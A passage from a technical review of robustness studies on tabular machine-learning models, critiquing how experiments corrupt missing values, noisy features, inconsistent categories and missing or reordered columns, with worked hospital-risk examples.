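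For classification, Budach and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, a decision tree, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar rows) and a multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network. For regression, they used linear regression, ridge regression (which penalises large weights), a decision tree, a random forest and a multi-layer perceptron. They mostly kept the software's default settings, so tuning might have improved the scores.

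They varied six dimensions of data quality: the completeness, accuracy and consistent representation of the features, the accuracy of the labels, the share of duplicate rows and the balance between classes. After splitting each table 80:20, they corrupted the training and test sets separately, at levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds and plotted the average. They used artificial errors because earlier work had found that most benchmark datasets contain few real errors, and that these have little effect on performance.

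The score for classification is F1, averaged over the classes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall, the share of positive cases that the model flags. The score for regression is R², the share of the label's variance that the model explains. A model with an R² of 0 does no better than always predicting the mean.

| Fault | Task | Training set only | Test set only | Both |
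|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Classification | Small loss for most models | Faster loss, ending below the score for always choosing the larger class | Less loss than with test set only |
| Missing values | Regression | Heavy loss | Heaviest loss, especially for linear models | Least loss overall, with exceptions |
| Inaccurate values | Classification | Little loss at first for most models, then a steep fall | Steady loss, about 10% of F1 for linear models at a quality of 0.5 | Similar to training set only |
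| Inaccurate values | Regression | Slow loss at first, then faster | Heaviest loss | Less loss than with test set only |
| Inconsistent categories | Classification | Limited loss | Slight, slow loss | Less loss than with test set only |
| Inconsistent categories | Regression | Small loss, except for linear regression | Heaviest loss, especially for ridge regression | Least loss on Houses and Cars |

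In regression, corrupting only the test set did the most damage for all three feature faults, as expected from the one-feature example. *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data* (Mohammed, Budach and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 19 algorithms with the same three scenarios.

### Missing values and placeholders

Budach and colleagues replaced missing values with placeholders outside a feature's normal range, such as −1 for age or "empty" for a film's genre. This makes the test harsher for a clean-trained model than missing values alone would. Patient D in the earlier hospital table has a risk score of 7.13, and the model flags scores above 5. Recording her age as −1 lowers her score to 2.93, so the model no longer flags her, whereas using the average age of 59 gives 5.93, which is still high enough to be flagged. Budach and colleagues acknowledge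 that a placeholder of −1000 might give different results from −1, and in this example it would lower her score to −47.02.

The one-feature model shows how large this effect can be. If a fifth of the values are missing and replaced with a placeholder three standard deviations above the mean, the mean squared error is 2 when the gaps occur only in the test set, 0.46 when they occur only in training and 0.71 when they occur in both. If a model trained on clean data is tested with the gaps filled by the feature's mean instead, the error is 0.2. Most of the added error in the test-only case therefore comes from the placeholder, and the published curves cannot separate its effect from that of the lost information.

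In classification, training with less than 40% of the values missing caused no significant loss in performance and made the models more robust to missing values in the test set. One exception was the support vector machine on Telco, whose score dropped sharply once more than half of the training values were missing.

In regression, the random forest's performance usually declined most slowly, and much more slowly than a single decision tree's. A placeholder that sends a patient's record down the wrong branch of one tree may not affect the other trees.

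The Houses results don't fit the simple example, because the models did better with missing values in both sets than with missing values in the training set alone, until fewer than a fifth of the values remained. Independent noise with mean zero in the test inputs can only add to a fixed linear model's average squared error, so such a model can't behave this way. Budach and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted, as Houses has 79 features and only 1,460 rows. On IMDB and Cars, performance fell faster when both sets were incomplete than when only the training set was.

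### Inaccurate values

To make categorical columns inaccurate, Budach and colleagues replaced a chosen share of the values in each column with a different category. They kept the random seed fixed, so the rows affected at 20% include those affected at 10%. For numerical columns, they added noise to every row, drawn from a normal distribution with a variance equal to the corruption level and then multiplied by the column's mean.

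Scaling noise by each column's mean can make one column unusable and leave another usable at the same corruption level. If blood pressure has a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20, corruption at level 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 41, about twice the normal spread. If creatinine has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the added noise has a standard deviation of only 0.32, less than the normal spread.

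For classification, corrupting only the test set was not clearly the worst option. Performance fell roughly linearly and mostly stayed above the baseline, whereas heavy corruption of the training set sometimes caused a sudden collapse. On Telco, the two linear classifiers lost little performance at first, then fell quickly to the score from always predicting the larger class.

The way categories change may explain this. In a column with two categories, replacing half the values removes all information. Replacing 90% reverses the column, so most smokers are recorded as non-smokers. A model trained on that column learns the relationship backwards, so it is wrong on clean rows but works on test rows with the same reversal. This effect could be large in Telco, where 16 of the 19 features are categorical. Budach and colleagues also saw some regression scores stagnate or improve at very low quality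 when both sets were corrupted, and suggest that the errors in the two sets had begun to align.

A test of deployment faults should leave the test labels unchanged, because wrong labels lower the measured score without making the model worse. When Budach and colleagues corrupted only the test labels, an additional 20% of wrong labels lowered the measured F1 by up to about 10%. With 40% of the Telco test labels wrong, a classifier could appear worse than the baseline.

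### Inconsistent representation

A column is inconsistent when it represents the same thing in more than one way, such as "New York" and "NYC". Budach and colleagues define a column's inconsistency as the smallest number of replacements that would make it consistent, divided by the number of rows. A dataset's consistency is 1 minus the average inconsistency of its columns. The definition covers only categories, so it does not count a laboratory's change of units as an inconsistency.

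Corrupting a column meant choosing a share of its rows at random and replacing each value there with a new version of the same value. New versions of text had a number added to the end, so "smoker" might become "smoker1", and new versions of integer codes were integers above the highest existing one. In one set of experiments each value had two versions, including the original, and in another it had five.

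More replacements do not always mean less consistency.

| Share of rows replaced | Inconsistency, two versions | Inconsistency, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.75 |

When a value has two versions, replacing every "smoker" with "smoker1" makes the column perfectly consistent again, but none of the replaced values match the spelling in the clean training data. The model's performance depends on whether its inputs agree with its training data, which the consistency score doesn't measure because it is computed on one set alone. The share of replaced values is therefore the better measure of severity for a model trained on clean data.

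The encoding explains the failure. Budach and colleagues gave each category its own column, with a 1 for rows in that category and a 0 for all others. When "smoker" becomes "smoker1", the "smoker" column changes to 0. They attribute the weakness of linear models to columns "that were never 1 during training", which implies that the new spellings had their own columns, whose weights could not be learned from the training data. An encoder frozen after training would have no column for the new spelling and would have to ignore the value or reject the row.

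If both spellings occur in training, the model can learn the same effect for each and then handle either one in the test set, though it has fewer examples of each to learn from. For example, a category with 50 patients has about ten per spelling if there are five spellings and 80% of rows are replaced.

If every training value is replaced, the training set no longer contains the original spelling, and the model fails on a clean test set. If the test set has the same single replacement, the two sets still match and only the names have changed. The regression results follow this pattern. With two spellings of each value and both sets corrupted, performance rose again as the new spelling became the majority.

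The effect was larger on IMDB than on Houses or Cars, possibly because two-thirds of IMDB's features are categorical. Decision trees, random forests and neural networks were mostly more stable than the linear models.

Budach and colleagues rate the overall effect of inconsistent representation as low and suggest that developers of classifiers can skip unifying it. That advice is reasonable for a table where the same variants appear in training and in use. It is riskier for a data feed that may introduce new codes, especially with regression, where new spellings that appeared only in the test set did the most damage. Training on "smoker1" also doesn't help these models handle "current smoker", because the encoding treats every spelling as an unrelated category.

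### Noise added on purpose

*Stochastic Perturbations of Tabular Features for Non-Deterministic Inference with Automunge* (Teague, 2022) describes how Automunge, an open-source library that prepares tables for machine learning, can add noise to the training features, to the features given to a trained model, or to both. Noise at prediction is meant to make the model's output vary, which Teague argues could protect against attacks designed for one exact input and might help with fairness.

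The software scales each numeric column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adds Gaussian noise to cells selected at random with a fixed probability. In categorical columns, it replaces selected values with others drawn according to their frequency in the training data. It also offers swap noise, which resembles shuffling scattered cells within a column.

Teague found that models tolerated much larger noise when it affected fewer cells. Noise with standard deviation s in a share p of the cells adds ps² to the variance of the input. For a linear model judged by squared error, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in 1% of cells therefore does the same average damage as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every cell. Rare, large errors have less effect on classification accuracy, because noise that reaches only 3% of the rows cannot lower accuracy by more than three percentage points,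 however large the noise is.

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, appeared robust to mild noise at prediction. Teague therefore suggests that developers could add such noise when predicting with models they have already trained, which corresponds to training on clean data and testing on corrupted data. For neural networks, he expects that adding matching noise during training would reduce the loss, as it does in the one-feature example.

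In this use, the operator chooses the noise and can train the model for it. A hospital cannot do this when its laboratory changes units without warning. Robustness to mild Gaussian noise is also weak evidence that a model will handle a unit change, which affects every row in the same direction.

### Learning from columns of known quality

Sabella and colleagues corrupt only the training features. They ask whether a neural network can learn more from a faulty table if it receives a quality score between 0 and 1 for each column.

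Their method, QuAIL, multiplies each feature by a learned number called a gate. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty,

(λ / D) Σ w_j (g_j − a_j)²,

where D is the number of features, g_j is the gate for feature j and a_j is an anchor. The weight w_j is larger for columns with lower quality scores, and λ sets the overall strength. The penalty lets the gates of reliable columns move freely but holds those of unreliable columns close to their anchors. Every few passes through the data, the anchors move to the current gates, so an unreliable column's gate can still change, but slowly.

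Sabella and colleagues tested the method on 50 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. They corrupted 40% of the cells in a sixteenth of the columns, 20% in an eighth, 10% in a quarter and 5% in the rest, which comes to about 10% of all cells. In the random version, the noise in a numerical column has a standard deviation one tenth of the column's own, and 30% of the corrupted cells become missing. In the other version, the noise grows with the value, extreme values go missing more often, and an error in one numerical column often spreads to others in the same row. Categories in this version tend to change to one particular wrong category.

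| Corruption of the training features | Average gain in F1, classification | Average gain in R², regression |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.99% | 2.99% |
| Dependent on the values | 1.90% | 1.30% |

QuAIL's gains are averages relative to the best ordinary multi-layer perceptron, excluding extreme datasets. They are larger on small tables. Part of the gain may come from extra tuning, because the search for its settings began from the eight best configurations of the ordinary network.

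Even a large gain in this experiment would be little evidence of how a model handles unforeseen faults after deployment, because only the training set is corrupted. In the one-feature example, noise with a tenth of the feature's standard deviation has a variance of 0.01. Even if it affects every cell, it raises the error by only 0.0001 when it is confined to training, but by 0.01 when a model trained on clean data receives it in use. The missing values and wrong categories probably do more harm than this noise, but they too are absent from the test set.

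QuAIL also requires advance information about which columns are unreliable, and its gates stay fixed after training. If a column with a high quality score breaks later, the gate still passes its values through. The method could even increase the damage. In the earlier example of two identical weight columns, if the model relied only on the more trusted copy, shuffling that copy would add 18 to the error instead of 4.5.

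### Irrelevant columns, wrong labels and shortcuts

*Table2Image* presents a neural network that converts each row into a small image before classifying it, and tests it under three conditions.

The first condition adds columns of random numbers to both the training set and the test set and leaves the original features intact. The number of added columns is between 5% and 20% of the number of original features. In ordinary linear regression, each irrelevant column is expected to add only about 1/n of the noise variance to the error, where n is the number of training rows. Adding four such columns to a table with 20 features and 1,000 rows would raise the error by about 0.4% of the noise variance. This condition tests whether a model can ignore useless information, whereas a deployment fault corrupts useful information.

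In the noisy-label condition, 5% to 20% of the training labels change to another class, while all features and the test labels stay clean. This condition measures how well a model learns from wrong labels, so a good result gives no evidence about how the model handles corrupted inputs.

The shortcut condition comes closest to a deployment fault. It adds one column to both sets, which matches the label in 60% to 100% of the training rows but is random in the test set. When the classes are equally common, this is equivalent to shuffling the added column in the test set. With two classes and a 90% match, a model that used only that column would be right 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in the test.

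*Table2Image* also measures how much predictions vary between two random versions of the same corruption. A row scores 1 if its predicted class changes; otherwise, it scores half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. Predictions were not always stable even when average performance was strong, and five-run averages like those of Budach and colleagues can hide this instability.

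The shortcut test measures dependence on one artificial column whose strength the investigator sets. When that column matches the label in 100% of training rows, a model that relies on it scores at least as well in training as one that uses the real features, so failure in that case is hardly surprising. A real table may spread the same information over several columns, and a fault may leave the broken column partly informative or shift all its values in one direction. A model could therefore resist the shortcut and still fail when creatinine is recorded in the wrong unit.

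## Missing and replaced features in the TabTransformer and TabFSBench experiments

Features in a table often carry overlapping information. A patient's medication is a clue to her diagnosis, for example, so a network could in principle compensate for a wrong diagnosis code by using the rest of her record. Huang, Khetan and colleagues (2020) suggested in *TabTransformer* that their network does something like this, based on an early test that corrupted rows only after training.

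### Embeddings and attention

TabTransformer represents each category in a table by an embedding, a list of 32 numbers learned in training. "Smoker" and "non-smoker", for example, have different embeddings. Part of each embedding is shared by all categories in a column, so the network can tell the columns apart without relying on their order. Each column also has an embedding for missing values.

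Six Transformer layers then mix the embeddings of a row. In each layer, learned matrices turn every embedding into a query, a key and a value. If Q, K and V hold these for all the categorical features of one patient, and k is the length of a key, the layer calculates

AV, where A = softmax(QKᵀ / √k).

Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The result for each feature is a weighted average over all the features, with the most weight on those whose keys match its query. This operation, called attention, gives "smoker" a different embedding in the record of a patient with lung disease than in a healthy patient's. The network joins these "contextual" embeddings to the numerical features, which bypass the Transformer layers, and passes everything to a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which makes the prediction.

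The comparison model is TabTransformer without the Transformer layers, which leaves an ordinary MLP. On 15 clean datasets with two classes, TabTransformer had a mean AUROC of 0.828, the MLP 0.818 and gradient-boosted trees 0.829.

### Replacing and deleting categories

Huang and colleagues corrupted only the categorical features in the test rows of three datasets. In one test they replaced values with random ones from the same column. In the other they deleted values and gave the network the average of the column's category embeddings. They did not use the separate embedding for missing values because the datasets had too few missing values to train it.

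The results appear as curves, scaled so that TabTransformer's score on clean data is 1. TabTransformer's score fell less than the MLP's in both tests, and its lead grew with the amount of noise. The clearest case is the Blastchar dataset, where the MLP scored slightly higher on clean rows (0.839 against 0.835) but fell well behind as the noise increased.

The share of replaced values can overstate how severe such a test is. If a column has two categories and each replacement is equally likely to be either one, half of the replacements will match the original value on average. Replacing 40% of the column's values then changes only about 20% of the column.

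To explain the result, Huang and colleagues conjecture that information from the correct features partly corrects a noisy one. This is plausible when the features carry overlapping information, but mixing embeddings does not correct an error by itself. Suppose two embeddings are single numbers, attention replaces both with their average, and the prediction is the sum of the results. Averaging leaves the sum unchanged, so an error in one feature changes the prediction as much as it would without attention, and the error is now in both embeddings. To correct an error, the network has to give a value less weight when it conflicts with the rest of the row. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the values, but clean training rows contain few conflicts from which the network could learn to do it.

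Other explanations fit the curves equally well. The numerical features stayed intact, so a network that relied on them more would also lose less. The Transformer layers also make the network deeper, and a deeper MLP might have done better than the one tested. A more direct experiment would separately corrupt a column that the other columns can predict and a column unrelated to the rest. If TabTransformer's advantage comes from using other columns to correct corrupted values, it should disappear for the unrelated column.

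Huang and colleagues also compared TabTransformer's robustness only with the MLP's, although boosted trees had matched TabTransformer on clean data. Because they did not corrupt the numerical features, their results do not cover a change of units or a creatinine value from the wrong patient.

### Clinical notes as intact information

*P-Transformer*, the network that reads clinical notes alongside a table, gives some evidence that intact information can make up for faulty features. It turns each cell into a sentence, such as one stating the patient's age, and encodes it with a pretrained language model. It predicts the length of an operation from 71,082 records at a Singapore hospital, and the length of stay and risk of death for 38,648 intensive care patients in the United States.

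When table features were corrupted, the network's lead over its competitors was larger on the surgical data, where about 15% of the notes are missing, than on the intensive care data, where about 65% are. TransTab, another network that reads text, also withstood heavy corruption better than most, despite mediocre scores otherwise. Both observations fit the paper's explanation that the intact notes help.

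On clean data, removing the notes raises *P-Transformer*'s root mean squared error (RMSE) for the length of an operation from 1.197 to 1.340, almost the same as the 1.343 of its best competitor. Repeating the corruption test without the notes would show whether the network itself adds any resilience. It is also unclear from the paper whether the training rows were corrupted too, so the test result may not describe a model trained on clean data.

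### Missing cells and missing columns

Scattered gaps and a column missing from every row can have different effects even if the same number of cells is missing.

In the earlier linear model with independent features and weights of 3, 2 and 1, replacing a missing column with its mean adds 9, 4 or 1 respectively to the mean squared error. If a third of all cells are missing at random, the increase is 4.67, the average of those three. The increase therefore depends heavily on which column is missing, but stays about the same from one random set of missing cells to another.

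A missing column can also shift every prediction relative to a fixed threshold. Suppose creatinine is missing for all four patients in the hospital table and the hospital fills it with the average, 1.525. The risk scores become 3.845, 5.025, 5.665 and 6.255. Patient B's score rises from 4.50 to 5.025, above the threshold of 5, so the model wrongly flags B. Accuracy drops from 100% to 75%, but the order of the patients is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 1.

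The options for repair also differ. If creatinine is missing for only some incoming patients, staff can use the other patients' values to check whether the average has changed since training. If the whole column is missing, they have only the training data.

*SHIFT* (2026) describes a severe real case. Its models predict survival in a type of lung cancer and train on 197 genomic features, but one outside group of patients has only 22 of them. The standard models need the other 175 filled in, either with training averages or with values from the most similar training patients. *SHIFT*'s own model works without filling the gaps and outperforms the standard models. However, its best overall C-index is 0.570, so most of the predictive information may still be missing. The C-index measures how well a model orders patients by survival time, and 0.5 is chance.

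### The TabFSBench experiments

*TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested missing columns on a larger scale, with 24 models and 12 datasets. It uses "feature shift" to mean a change in the set of available features between training and use. This includes both new and missing columns, but the benchmark covers only missing ones because ordinary models ignore new columns.

Four of the datasets have two classes, four have more than two, and four require a numerical prediction. They range from 150 iris flowers with four measurements to 83,733 rows with 54 features. The models fall into four categories:

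- three collections of decision trees: XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost
- 18 deep-learning models, including an MLP, TabTransformer and TabPFN, which is pretrained to predict from labelled example rows
- Llama3-8B, a general language model that receives each row as a list of column names and values
- TabLLM and UniPredict, two language models adapted to tables.

All the experiments train models with every feature present. Cheng and colleagues then remove columns from the test set in four scenarios, ranking the columns by the absolute value of their correlation with the label.

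| Scenario | Columns missing from the test set |
|---|---|
| Single | One column at a time, from the weakest correlation to the strongest |
| Most relevant | A growing set, starting with the strongest correlation |
| Least relevant | A growing set, starting with the weakest correlation |
| Random | Random sets of growing size, averaged over up to 10,000 sets for each size |

The score is accuracy or AUROC for classification and RMSE for regression. The robustness measure Δ is the relative drop defined earlier with its sign reversed, so it is negative when accuracy falls and positive when RMSE rises.

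### The choice of fill value

Most of these models need a value in every column. Cheng and colleagues fill missing numbers with the training mean and missing categories with the most frequent one. They chose this after comparing it with random values and with each model's own method for handling missing values. CatBoost's own method treats a missing value as lower than any real one, XGBoost's sends the row down the left branch, and most of the neural networks insert a zero. The table shows average scores with half of the features missing.

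| Model | Own method | Mean or most frequent value | Random value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 0.733 | 0.747 | 0.702 |
| XGBoost | 0.673 | 0.720 | 0.681 |
| MLP | 0.639 | 0.803 | 0.585 |
| TabPFN | 0.741 | 0.803 | 0.698 |
| TabTransformer | 0.469 | 0.513 | 0.459 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.720 | 0.677 | 0.502 |

The value used to replace missing features can change which model performs better. The MLP performs much worse than CatBoost when each uses its own method, but better when both receive averages. For numerical features scaled to a mean of zero, inserting a zero is the same as inserting the mean, so the MLP's gain of 0.164 from using averages must come from columns where the two values differ.

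Llama3-8B is the exception, because it does better without a fill value when 30% to 80% of the features are missing. This is presumably because a language model can read a shorter list of features but would take an average as the patient's actual value. Using a common fill value makes the test uniform but puts this model at a disadvantage.

As in the linear model, replacing a feature with random values usually does more damage than replacing it with its average. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore probably underestimate the harm from a fault that supplies wrong values instead of none.

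Even a good fill value leaves some of the information in the remaining columns unused. Models that Cheng and colleagues trained directly on the reduced tables consistently did better than those that lost columns after training. For example, suppose a linear model has two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the feature with weight 3 goes missing, replacing it with its mean adds 9 to the mean squared error. Retraining on the other feature reduces the added error to 9 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.24, because that feature carries part of the same information. Predicting the missing feature from the remaining one gives the same result without retraining.

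### Small losses and low scores

Cheng and colleagues conclude from the full set of results that most models perform poorly when features are missing. The table shows the accuracy ranks of ten of the 24 models on the two-class datasets, where rank 1 is the most accurate.

| Model | Rank with all features | Δ, 20% missing | Δ, 60% missing | Rank, 60% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA (compares a row with similar training rows) | 1 | −16.1% | −30.1% | 24 |
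| CatBoost | 2 | −3.5% | −15.5% | 5 |
| XGBoost | 3 | −7.6% | −26.1% | 23 |
| TabPFN | 7 | −4.8% | −16.5% | 12 |
| SAINT (attention across columns and rows) | 8 | −1.6% | −7.2% | 2 |
| TabLLM | 9 | −2.2% | −5.6% | 3 |
| MLP | 13 | −2.4% | −10.7% | 6 |
| UniPredict | 15 | −1.9% | −5.8% | 1 |
| NODE (a network built from soft decision trees) | 22 | −0.9% | −6.1% | 16 |
| TabTransformer | 24 | −1.6% | −7.8% | 20 |

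ModernNCA goes from first place to last, perhaps because a row full of averages resembles the wrong training rows. The two language models adapted to tables degrade the least. The benchmark does not rule out that some of their advantage comes from having these public datasets in their pretraining data. They also cannot handle the regression datasets, so their overall ranks are not comparable with those of the other models.

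In TabFSBench, TabTransformer loses less performance than the MLP when features are missing, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result. But it ranks below the MLP at every level of missing features, even when none are missing. One reason may be that half of the 12 datasets have no categorical features, so the Transformer layers of the original design would have nothing to process.

Cheng and colleagues note that NODE, TabTransformer and another network, DANets, are robust partly because they perform poorly on complete data. In the regression results, TabTransformer's RMSE rises by an average of only 0.6% when every feature is missing. A model without any features can only make the same prediction for every row, and the RMSE of that prediction is at least the label's standard deviation. On a table where the RMSE rises by 0.6%, TabTransformer therefore explains at most about 1.2% of the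 label's variance with complete features. CatBoost's RMSE rises by 167% when every feature is missing, but it ranks best of all the models until more than 60% of the features are missing.

Accuracy can also fail to show a loss in performance. On Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers with 20 features, SAINT's accuracy is 69.5% both with all the features and without the four most relevant, but its AUROC falls from 0.732 to 0.604. SAINT probably puts every customer in the larger class in both cases, which would leave its accuracy unchanged even as its ranking of customers gets worse.

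XGBoost's accuracy on Credit falls from 75.0% with all features to 44.8% without the most relevant 30%, but rises back to 72.3% when all features are removed. When typical values replace the most relevant features, the model apparently switches its prediction for many customers from the larger class to the smaller one.

### When every column is missing

When every column is missing, all rows are identical, so a model that gives identical rows the same prediction has an accuracy equal to the share of rows in the class it predicts. ResNet's accuracy on Credit is then 56.5%, which is the average that would result if two-thirds of its training runs predicted the larger class (69.5% of customers) and one-third predicted the smaller.

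Some of the published figures fail this check. Nomao is a table with 118 features for deciding whether two business records refer to the same place. Seven neural networks score about 71% on it with every column missing, which suggests that the larger class makes up about 71% of the rows. CatBoost reportedly scores 89.2% under the same condition. A model without inputs could not achieve that, so either CatBoost received some of the original values or the figure is wrong.

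The same doubt applies to an experiment with CAAFE and OcTree, two methods that use a language model to write rules for filling in or replacing columns. With every original column missing, CatBoost's accuracy is 46.4% when the columns are filled with averages and 83.2% with CAAFE. Rows with no original values left are identical, and no rule can tell them apart, so the generated features probably used values that should have been missing. Cheng and colleagues see potential in these methods, but the experiment shows at most what would happen in a real fault if columns calculated from the missing ones survived.

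### Importance and loss

Cheng and colleagues' second main finding is that performance loss grows linearly with the importance of the missing features. Across the datasets, the loss correlates at 0.74 with the sum of the missing features' correlations with the label. The same tendency appears when only one column is missing. On Credit, the average AUROC of all 24 models falls from 0.634 with complete data to 0.629 without the weakest feature and 0.595 without the strongest.

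A correlation of 0.74 accounts for about 55% of the variation and does not show that the relationship is linear. Both quantities also tend to increase as more columns go missing, so some correlation between them is almost guaranteed.

For a linear model with correct weights and independent features, the loss depends instead on the exact sum of the squared correlations. Feature j's correlation with the label is ρ_j = w_jσ_j / σ_y, where σ_y is the label's standard deviation, so replacing the feature with its mean adds w_j²σ_j² = ρ_j²σ_y² to the mean squared error.

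In the model with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the label's variance is 15 and the correlations are 0.775, 0.516 and 0.258. The strongest feature's correlation equals the sum of the other two. But losing the strongest feature raises the mean squared error by 9, compared with 5 for losing the other two together, so losing one strong feature does more harm than losing several weak ones with the same total correlation.

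Each feature's correlation with the label is measured separately, so it also doesn't account for overlap between features. LightGBM's accuracy on Nomao falls only from 97.0% to 96.4% when half of the columns are missing, presumably because many of them measure similar things. A list of important columns is still a sensible guide to which data feeds need the most protection, provided the hospital also considers which columns could substitute for each other.

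Cheng and colleagues also report that missing categorical features do the most harm and missing numerical features the least. In one comparison, CatBoost's accuracy falls from 87.9% to 79.2% without categorical features and to 86.8% without numerical ones. But the two groups may differ in how well they predict the label, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data type.

### Clean performance as a guide

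The third finding is that models with better scores on complete data also tend to do better with missing features. Cheng and colleagues base this on the random scenario, averaging over all amounts of missing data. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the models' published ranks with all features and with some missing, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Task | 20% missing | 60% missing | 80% missing |
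|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 0.60 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| More than two classes | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Regression | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The finding holds well for regression and when few features are missing. For classification with most of the features missing, the ranking on clean data barely predicts which model will do best. A hospital that expects to lose an occasional column can reasonably start with the model that does best on complete records. If it might lose most of a patient's record, it needs to test the models on records with that much missing.

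### Why a value is missing

In practice, whether a value is missing often depends on the patient, unlike in TabTransformer's random deletions and TabFSBench's missing columns. If a clinic skips the creatinine test for its youngest patients, the values are missing at random, because the gaps depend on age, which is recorded. If the laboratory's machine returns a blank whenever creatinine exceeds its range, the values are missing not at random, because the gaps depend on the creatinine level itself.

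Why values are missing can matter more than how many are missing. Suppose the label equals creatinine, both creatinine and age are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A fifth of the creatinine values are missing. The hospital fills them either with the average or with a prediction from age, based on how the two are related in the complete training data.

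| Missing values | Mean squared error, filled with the average | Mean squared error, predicted from age |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.200 | 0.128 |
| The youngest fifth of patients | 0.285 | 0.128 |
| The highest fifth of creatinine values | 0.436 | 0.225 |

When missing values are filled with the average, losing the highest creatinine values does more than twice as much damage as losing the same number at random, and every affected patient gets a prediction that is too low. These patients are the most likely to have failing kidneys. Predicting the missing values from age removes the extra damage when the gaps depend on age, but not when they depend on creatinine. A test that deletes random cells would therefore make this laboratory fault look much less harmful than it is.

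The pattern of gaps can also change between training and use, a problem that *MIRRAMS* (2025) addresses with a training method.

Cheng and colleagues have begun to build a more realistic test from a heart disease dataset by grouping features according to the examination that produces them. One set of test patients lacks the two electrocardiogram features, and another lacks the two from an exercise stress test. Hospital data go missing more like this than one feature at a time. But the gaps are still artificial, because the original records are complete. In a real clinic, some patients would lack stress test results because they were too ill to exercise, so the missing results would themselves be evidence about their hearts.

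## Reordered columns and corrupted queries in tabular foundation models

A hospital using XGBoost trains it once on past patients, then applies it to new ones. TabPFN's developers pretrain it on millions of artificial tables, and the hospital does no further training. For each prediction, the hospital supplies past patients' records with their labels (the context) and the new patient's record (the query). A fault in the data can affect the context, the query or both, and its effect depends largely on whether the two still match.

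### Predicting from context rows

The second version of TabPFN gives every cell of the combined table its own embedding. Each of its 12 blocks then applies attention across columns, which relates a patient's creatinine to her age, and across rows, which compares her creatinine with that of the context patients. After the last block, the model computes its prediction from the query row. Its weights never change, so a single forward pass serves as both training and prediction.

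TabICL, a similar model, compresses each row into a single vector before it compares patients. It embeds each value based on that value and the others in its column, then combines the embeddings in each row. After adding the labels to the context vectors, it works only with whole rows.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* looks for simple rules that reproduce what these models do. TabPFN's predictions resemble a weighted vote among the context rows:

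p(c) = Σ a_i, summed over the context rows i with label c,

where a_i is the attention that the query pays to row i in a late layer. If a new patient's weights on patients A, B, C and D are 0.05, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, the vote gives a 90% chance of return, because C and D returned. Making all the weights equal lowered TabPFN's average accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49. TabICL behaves more as if it averaged the context rows of each class and chose the class whose average is nearest to the query. That rule has an accuracy of 0.854, against 0.864 for the model itself.

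Under both rules, the prediction depends on which context rows the query resembles. A wrong value in the query can make a patient resemble the wrong past patients, even if every context row is correct.

### What counts as clean

For these models, "clean training" has to mean that the context contains no deliberately added errors, whatever the pretraining data contained. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, note that the artificial tables used to pretrain TabPFN contain missing values, outliers and irrelevant columns. A missing value in a query is therefore not new to TabPFN, even though the hospital's context has none.

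A test also has to freeze the context along with the weights. If the hospital's software keeps adding recent patients to the context, faulty rows will soon appear in both the context and the queries after the laboratory changes its units. The experiment then no longer measures how a model with clean examples handles a faulty query.

Because of the same flexibility, staff who know about the new units can fix the mismatch quickly by converting the creatinine column in the context. The next prediction will then use matching values, without retraining.

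### Two ways to reorder the columns

Reordering the columns of the context and the query in the same way changes no information, but reordering only the query's columns misaligns them with the context. A nearest-neighbour rule shows the difference. The context is the four patients in the hospital table, and the new patient is 80 years old, weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine of 2.3. The table gives her distance from each context patient (the square root of the summed squared differences), first in the original order and then with creatinine moved to the front.

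| Context patient | Returned | Original order | Context and query reordered | Query alone reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 46.1 | 46.1 | 69.5 |
| B | no | 45.5 | 45.5 | 78.0 |
| C | yes | 18.4 | 18.4 | 87.9 |
| D | yes | 3.6 | 3.6 | 101.6 |

When the columns are reordered in both the query and the four patients' records, every distance stays the same and D remains the closest match. When only the query is reordered, the rule compares the query patient's creatinine with the others' ages, and the ranking of the four patients reverses. Patient A, aged 34, becomes the closest match, so the prediction changes from return to no return. A real model would scale the columns first, but it would still compare the wrong quantities.

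Reordering the columns in the same way in both the context and the query does not change the correct answer, so a model whose prediction changes has a design flaw.

### How much the order matters

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* reorders the columns in both the context and the query, using three random orders for each of five random seeds. For each dataset, it records the gap between the best and worst accuracy. It also removes the part of each model that marks a column's position, without retraining it. The table gives the gaps in percentage points for 45 datasets and the average accuracy for 49.

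| Model | Median gap | Largest gap | Accuracy | Accuracy without position signal | Reorderings that then have no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, version 2 | 2.67 | 8.02 | 0.854 | 0.854 | moving whole pairs of columns |
| TabICL, version 1 | 2.38 | 8.00 | 0.851 | 0.697 | any |
| TabICL, version 2 | 1.54 | 5.33 | 0.864 | 0.862 | moving columns from the end to the front |

The gaps between the best and worst trials may reflect differences in patients as well as column order, because each seed also draws a new split into context and query.

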